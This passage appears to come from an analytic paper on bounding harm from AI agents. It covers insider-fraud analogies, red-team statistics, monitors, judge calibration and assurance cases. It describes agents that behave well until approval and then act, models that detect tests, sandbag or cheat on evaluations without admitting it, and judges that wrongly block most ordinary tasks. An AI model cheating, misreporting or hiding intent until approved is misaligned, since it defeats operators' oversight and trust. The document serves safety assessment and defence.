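Many checks on employees work because two people rarely share a dishonest aim. If one employee orders goods and another pays the bill, the first has to recruit the second to defeat the check, and the second may refuse and report the attempt. Copies of one model may share an aim without any recruiting. In ACFE's data, frauds by three or more people cost almost six times as much as frauds by one person, though they lasted no longer. If two copies of an untrusted model order the goods and pay the bill, an operator should expect losses closer to those from the group frauds.

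Replacing staff with copies would also remove people who might speak up. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so they helped expose roughly 24% of all frauds. Customers, who gave 21% of the tips, and suppliers, who gave 11%, would remain, but they see only the harm that reaches them.

Agents also work faster than people, and how much more harm this lets them do depends on how they are discovered. Suppose an agent handles ten times as many transactions as a clerk and steals the same amount per transaction, which comes to $63,000 a month at the employees' typical rate. If each theft carries the same risk of exposure, the agent would typically be discovered after three and a half weeks, having taken about $50,000, the same total as the clerk. If the thefts are discovered only through an event on a fixed date, such as an annual audit, the agent continues for the full eight months and takes about $504,000.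 A daily limit on actions would slow the agent to the clerk's pace, as a spending cap does for purchases. These calculations are less useful for a single destructive act, which can be over in nine seconds, before anyone can intervene.

Human insiders and AI agents also face different punishments. Employers dismissed 68% of the people who committed these frauds. They referred 54% of cases to the police or other authorities, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. Such penalties presumably deter some employees, though ACFE's data cover only those who weren't deterred. An agent can't go to prison or lose its savings. Discovery would probably end its deployment, which gives a scheming agent with long-term aims a reason to be careful but not to be honest.

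People who commit fraud also tend to show behavioural warning signs, and ACFE found at least one in 84% of them. The signs it associates with the largest losses include refusing to take holidays and being unusually close to a supplier or customer. Investigators noted these signs after they knew who was guilty, and many honest people skip holidays, so the signs would have been less useful beforehand than the 84% figure suggests. Anyone monitoring an AI agent would lack even this imperfect evidence.

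In other ways agents are much easier to supervise. Enforcement software can record every action in a log that the agent has no permission to change, which prevents the forged and altered records common in human fraud. If the operator has kept the exact model and everything it saw, an investigator can also rerun the model with one fact changed, which is impossible with a clerk. That would be better evidence than the "confession" Crane received, in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The model generated that confession after the deletion, and it may have little to do with the actual cause.

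Operators can also erase an agent's memory at the end of every day. Jia Tan had to keep one plan going for more than two years, which would be much harder for an agent that forgot everything overnight. But a reset doesn't change aims that come from training, and it usually leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. Human insiders who had worked for their employer for less than a year caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those who had been there more than ten years. A new employee normally starts with little authority and gains more over time, whereas a fresh copy of an agent often starts with all the authority of the copy it replaces.

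Some employers require staff who handle money to take a holiday, so that a colleague covers the job and may notice irregularities. The maintenance company could do the same by giving its agent's work to a model from another developer for a week, at short notice, and asking that model to report anything odd.

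## Whether adversarial testing can set an upper limit on harm

Accidents give a minimum for residual harm, but an operator deciding whether to deploy an agent also wants a maximum. The usual way to look for one is a red-team evaluation, in which people or models play the adversary and try to cause as much harm as they can.

### Searching for the worst compliant run

Enforcement logs count violations, so they record zero for an agent that uses only approved actions, however much damage it does. A red team limited to the same actions measures the damage itself. For the maintenance agent, the company could copy its product to an isolated test system, give the testers the agent's four permissions and ask them to cause the largest loss they can. If they get $40,000 of simulated damage past the automatic tests and the reviewers, the residual harm *M* is at least $40,000.

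When testers find a way for the agent to do more harm than previously known, they raise the minimum estimate of possible harm, as an accident would, but without hurting any customers. Only an unsuccessful search could support a maximum, and it is much harder to interpret.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports growing evidence from controlled experiments that AI systems undermine human control under specific circumstances, so red teams have some reason to expect to find such behavior. But many sabotage tests check whether a model will do harm, not how much it could do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. Language models, backed by human reviewers, checked the transcripts for sabotage. A newer version starts the model partway through a task, after earlier reasoning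 and actions that show an intent to sabotage. A model that passes both versions may still be able to do great damage. To estimate residual harm, testers have to assume the model intends sabotage and measure how much harm it can do.

### What a clean result means

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of a harmful outcome, and the trials are independent. The chance that all *n* trials come out clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

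(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If 300 trials produce no harmful outcomes, the upper limit on the rate of harm is 1%, because a system with a higher rate would get through 300 trials without harm less than 5% of the time. But a rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 harmful outcomes in a million similar tasks. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses this "rule of three" to plan its experiments and estimates that it takes a few hundred runs of each combination it tests to claim a damage rate below 1%.

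The limit applies to how often harm happens and leaves out how bad it is. If the maintenance agent submits 300 patches a month, a rate of 1% allows three harmful ones. Suppose a harmful patch could cost $10 million, and the company wants to keep its expected loss below $1,000 a month. It would need

300 × (3/*n*) × $10,000,000 ≤ $1,000,

which takes nine million clean trials.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates when adversarial testing becomes impractical. A system that does harm once in 1,000 trials would pass a 520-trial test 59.4% of the time. Reducing its chance of passing to below 5% takes 2,995 trials, and for a system that does harm once in 100,000 trials, it takes nearly 300,000. At a harm rate of 1%, though, 299 trials are enough. Kaur uses this to defend testing against people who call it worthless. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%,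 520 trials without harm shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. Even a single failure in 520 trials would favour the lower rate, though less strongly, because a system with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average.

These calculations require *n* to be the number of independent trials, which testers can easily overstate. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of a telecom customer-service agent. One rule was never violated, which seems to limit its violation rate to 0.66%. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Counting each task as one independent trial raises the limit to 2.6%.

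Skilled red-teaming shrinks *n* much further. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on what the last one revealed, has run one trial by Kaur's count. That one trial can still be worth a lot if the expert is good at telling unsafe systems from safe ones. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a campaign finds harm in an unsafe system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

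(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

If testers report a failure in 90% of unsafe systems (*q*<sub>1</sub>) and 10% of safe ones (*q*<sub>0</sub>), one clean campaign cuts the odds that a system is unsafe ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials for the same reduction if an unsafe system fails once in 1,000 trials. If *q*<sub>0</sub> is 85%, the clean campaign cuts the odds by only a third, because testers who find fault with nearly every system give the operator little information when they find none.

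All of these rates are invented. To measure *q*<sub>1</sub>, testers need a system they know is unsafe. The maintenance company could leave a known harmful route open in a copy of its system and see how many red teams find it. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build comparable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, nobody can tell how strongly a clean result suggests that a system is safe.

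### An agent that chooses when to act

The rule of three assumes that the harm rate stays the same after the test. That assumption fails if an agent behaves well only until the operator approves it, and running more trials doesn't fix this.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves this for an adversary that copies an honest system exactly until approval and acts afterwards. Let *H* be the number of uninspected tasks that approval allows, *v* the harm rate once the adversary acts, *p*<sub>0</sub> the honest system's harm rate, and *c* the chance that an honest system wins approval. The expected number of extra harmful outcomes is

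*H* × (*v* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) × *c*.

In the proof, the two systems produce the same observations until approval, so the test approves them equally often. After approval, each task adds *v* − *p*<sub>0</sub> to the expected harm. If the maintenance agent could make half its patches harmful, an honest agent made 1% harmful by accident, and honest agents passed 95% of the time, then 300 uninspected patches would include about 140 extra harmful ones on average. The number of test trials doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test can reduce the harm only by rejecting more honest agents.

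The theorem applies only if the adversary knows when approval has happened and keeps its access afterwards, and if the approval is permanent. In Singh's experiments, the adversary was a separate program interfering with an agent, so they don't show that a scheming model could do the same. They do show that an agent can pass an assessment and then violate security goals when an adversary interferes. All 48 test histories in one experiment ended in approval. In the tasks that followed, the agent violated security goals in 96 of 192 when the adversary was active and in none of 191 when it was not. In another experiment, a language model playing the adversary had only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards.

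*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that models can now often detect when someone is testing them, and it lists tests that they can't distinguish from real use as a research priority. If a model decides once that it is being tested and behaves well from then on, every later trial reflects that one decision, so 300 clean trials might be little more informative than one. Kaur similarly argues that such a policy limits how much all the results together can reveal.

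The testers, whether people or models, may also be less capable than the agent. A clean result shows only that they found no way to do serious harm with the approved actions in the time they had, and a more capable agent might find one. An operator could match the agent's ability by having the same model play the adversary, but a scheming model would have a reason to do badly on purpose. The operator could instead use a different model of similar or greater ability, if one exists, but the result would be out of date once a stronger agent took over the job.

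Singh's remedy is to keep monitoring the agent after approval and to make the approval revocable. In an experiment, a monitor counted violations and permanently stopped the agent once the evidence passed a threshold. The adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. Over 24 planned tasks, average violations fell from 12 to 3.81. Part of that reduction came from stopping the agent early, after about 12 tasks on average, but violations per completed task also fell, from one in two to about one in three. The monitor stopped none of the 48 agents that the adversary left alone. Singh also proves that, under this kind of monitor, harm above a chosen reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks instead of in proportion to it.

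The monitor needs prompt and trustworthy reports of harm. It would work for the maintenance agent's spending, which appears on a bill. A flaw in a patch may go unnoticed for months, and the monitor would have nothing to count until someone found it. No monitor of this kind can undo a severe act that happens before its first alarm.

### Judges that make mistakes

Someone or something has to decide whether each trial was clean. If the judge misses a share *m* of harmful outcomes, the rate of harm it notices is only *p*(1 − *m*), so the upper limit after *n* apparently clean trials becomes

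3 / [*n*(1 − *m*)].

After 300 trials, the upper limit rises from 1% to 2% if the judge misses half of the harm, and to 100% if it misses 99% of well-hidden flaws.

For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI used a language model as a monitor to find runs in which agents broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, although nobody had told it to. AISI refined the monitor several times and checked it against cases that people had identified, but still describes its figures as lower bounds. Asking the agents couldn't replace the monitor, because they didn't reliably admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

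Enforcement has the same problem when a rule calls for judgement. Theorem 1, Ray's result about which rules a gate can enforce, assumes that the gate gets correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal information. In practice, a language model may have to answer these questions by giving each proposed action a score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets fewer harmful actions through but blocks more harmless ones.

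For a fixed amount of information, the share of harmful actions a judge is allowed to miss determines the smallest share of harmless actions it must wrongly block. Ray derives this from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about the best possible test between two hypotheses. Combining several judges can't beat this limit if they all work from the same information, but giving a judge better information, such as who asked for the action, can. Small miss rates also add up over repeated attempts. If an agent makes 100 harmful attempts and the judge independently misses 1% of them, at least one gets through 63% of the time.

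An operator can calibrate the threshold by testing the judge on known violations. To keep the chance of an unsafe episode over *H* steps to at most *δ*, the operator sets the threshold so that the expected miss rate at each step is at most *δ*/*H*. For a 5% chance over 20 steps, that is 0.25%. A threshold that blocks every action also meets this limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the judge works, but it holds only on average, and only if the violations in real use resemble those in the calibration set.

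An adversary who can alter what the judge reads removes the resemblance. Let *η* be the most that such changes can add to the judge's miss rate. Ray's guarantee weakens to

chance of an unsafe episode ≤ *δ* + *H* × *η*.

With *δ* at 5%, *H* at 20 steps and *η* at 2%, the limit rises to 45%. With *η* at 5%, it exceeds 100% and no longer rules anything out. The operator can restore the original guarantee by aiming for a lower miss rate, but must first prove that *η* is smaller than *δ*/*H*. The stricter threshold may also block more honest work. A scheming agent writes much of the text that a judge would read, so an operator who calibrated on honest mistakes has little reason to expect the guarantee to hold.

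Ray's experiments suggest that calibration can make judges block many ordinary tasks even without an attack. In one, 23 judges scored 132 written instructions, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attack goals. The chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen attack goal above a randomly chosen ordinary task ranged from 66% to 85.8% across the judges. When Ray set a target miss rate of 5%, calibration led every judge to block everything. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1.0% of the attack goals but blocked 78.0% of the ordinary tasks. At a target of 20%, it missed 13.8% of the attack goals, but its true miss rate could have been as high as 26.4%, so the experiment didn't show that it met the target.

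Some of this caution reflects the small sample, which had only 35 harmful examples. The items were also bare instructions, without the context a judge would have in real use. Ray then made one fixed change to the text the judges read, leaving the underlying instruction alone. At a single threshold, the miss rate rose by between 20 and 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in that test. The other three showed no clear change. A more determined attacker might raise the miss rate further, so these increases don't give a maximum for *η*.

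In live runs, the judges' mistakes also changed what the agent did next. Ray reran an agent through 949 episodes with no gate, and again with each of two gates:

| Gate | Successful attacks | Share of calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge made attacks rare mostly by blocking nearly everything. The larger one's improvement could have been due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, the larger judge's gate prevented 29 attacks that succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. Blocking an action can lead an agent to try something else, which may be worse, so a red team has to test the agent and the gate together. Ray proves that records of runs without a gate, even combined with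 the judge's scores, can't in general show how well the gated system will perform.

### The assurance argument, claim by claim

An operator who wants to convince a customer or a regulator has to connect this evidence to a conclusion, which an assurance case does in writing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes relevant facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers developed the method for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose designs are specified in detail and rarely change. People discover an AI model's abilities after training it, and its developer may update it without the operator's control, so the evidence can go out of date while the case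 stays the same.

Huang's study of the telecom agent shows how to keep such a case from claiming more than its evidence supports. Huang sorts each claim into one of three groups: established, addressed but not established (some method could settle it, but the evidence falls short), and unaddressed (no method in use could settle it). The benchmark's own scoring, which mainly checks outcomes, failed 231 of the 456 runs. Checking the runs against 20 written rules, leaving out one about formatting, raised the total with some problem to 391. Checking whether what the agent had read supported certain actions raised it to 401, and an early-warning monitor raised it to 407. Huang doesn't count the other 49 runs as compliant, because they could contain failures that none of the four methods checks for.

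One rule forbade the agent to restore a phone line whose contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30, of which the benchmark scored 22 as successes. A gate that checked the contract record would have refused all 30 requests, so Huang counts the rule as established for a system with the gate and unmet for the system without it. Even with the gate, the guarantee covers only what the record shows, and the record could be wrong.

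Another run shows what rules about actions can miss. A customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data. The agent checked this twice, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them an extra gigabyte for $2. This broke none of the rules, because the agent had checked the usage and the price, and the amount was below the limit. A log of approved actions would list the sale as properly authorized.

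The following case applies Huang's categories to the maintenance agent. It assumes complete mediation and accurate logs, which the company would have to establish separately.

| Claim | Relevant evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took only approved actions last month | Enforcement logs | Established |
| It can't spend more than $200 in a day | The spending rule | Established while the rule is in force |
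| Its status messages carry at most 300 bits a day | A count of the possible messages, sent on a fixed schedule | Established |
| Fewer than 1% of its patches are harmful | Clean trials and later defect records | Addressed, not established |
| No compliant run can cost more than $1 million | Red-team searches, which can only disprove it | Unaddressed |
| The agent has no hidden aims | Nothing in the logs | Unaddressed |

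The first three claims don't depend on the agent's motives. Trials could establish the claim about patches for an agent that behaves the same way in tests and at work, if the trials are independent and the judges can recognize harm. The company can't assume this consistency in an untrusted model, so running more trials doesn't strengthen the claim. Alignment assessments are relevant to the last claim.

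Huang proves that an upper limit on the failures a test looks for gives no upper limit on the violations it lets pass, unless someone measures those violations separately. Results also don't carry over from one setting to another. Tests under attack measure only behaviour under attack, and a system with a new model, prompt or set of tools needs its own evidence.

Limits for separate routes to harm can be added together, but confidence in the total is lower than in each limit. Suppose the company could show, with 95% confidence in each figure, that a run had at most a 1% chance of causing harm through each of the five routes (bad work, hidden information, slow accumulation, combinations of steps and influence over people). Under Huang's rule, it could then claim a total chance of at most 5%, with 75% confidence. It could not claim a total without a figure for every route, including bad work.

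### Comparing lists instead of certifying one

Defenders of red-teaming can accept that it may not set an upper limit on harm and still recommend it for comparing the options an operator usually has to choose between. If testers do $40,000 of simulated damage with one list of approved actions and $2,000 with another, the company has a reason to prefer the second.

The reply is strongest when the testers succeed. Kaur points out that one reproduced failure shows a harmful result is possible, which no number of clean trials can rule out. The failure also shows which permission made the harm possible, and the company can check its logs to see how often the agent has needed that permission. If the red team did damage by changing the login code, and the agent has needed to change that code only once in a year, the company can take the permission away and have a person make the rare change. With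 its logs, the company needs only one successful attack, and no statistics, to learn that the agent had more authority than its work required.

Ranking systems by failure rate takes many more trials than finding a failure in one system. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 trials of each system to detect a fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability. That is more than twelve times the 299 trials that would usually reveal at least one failure in a system with a 1% rate. The eight test suites Kaur examined would detect such a fall between 15% and 59% of the time, so small differences between two lists will often be due to chance.

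Pairing the trials helps distinguish a real difference from chance. *ANI-Gamut* describes a plan to replay the same faults against each version of a system and look at the cases where only one version suffers damage. The maintenance company's red team could likewise try the same plans under both lists. If 12 plans out of 100 do damage only under the looser list and none does damage only under the tighter one, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

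The ranking can still mislead when the lists fail in different ways. One might allow many small losses that testers find quickly, and the other a single enormous loss that they never find. The comparison is more reliable when the tighter list only removes permissions from the looser one, since removing permissions can't create a new compliant run. The operator then already knows which list is safer, and the red team needs to show whether the difference is large enough to justify losing the work that the agent can no longer do.
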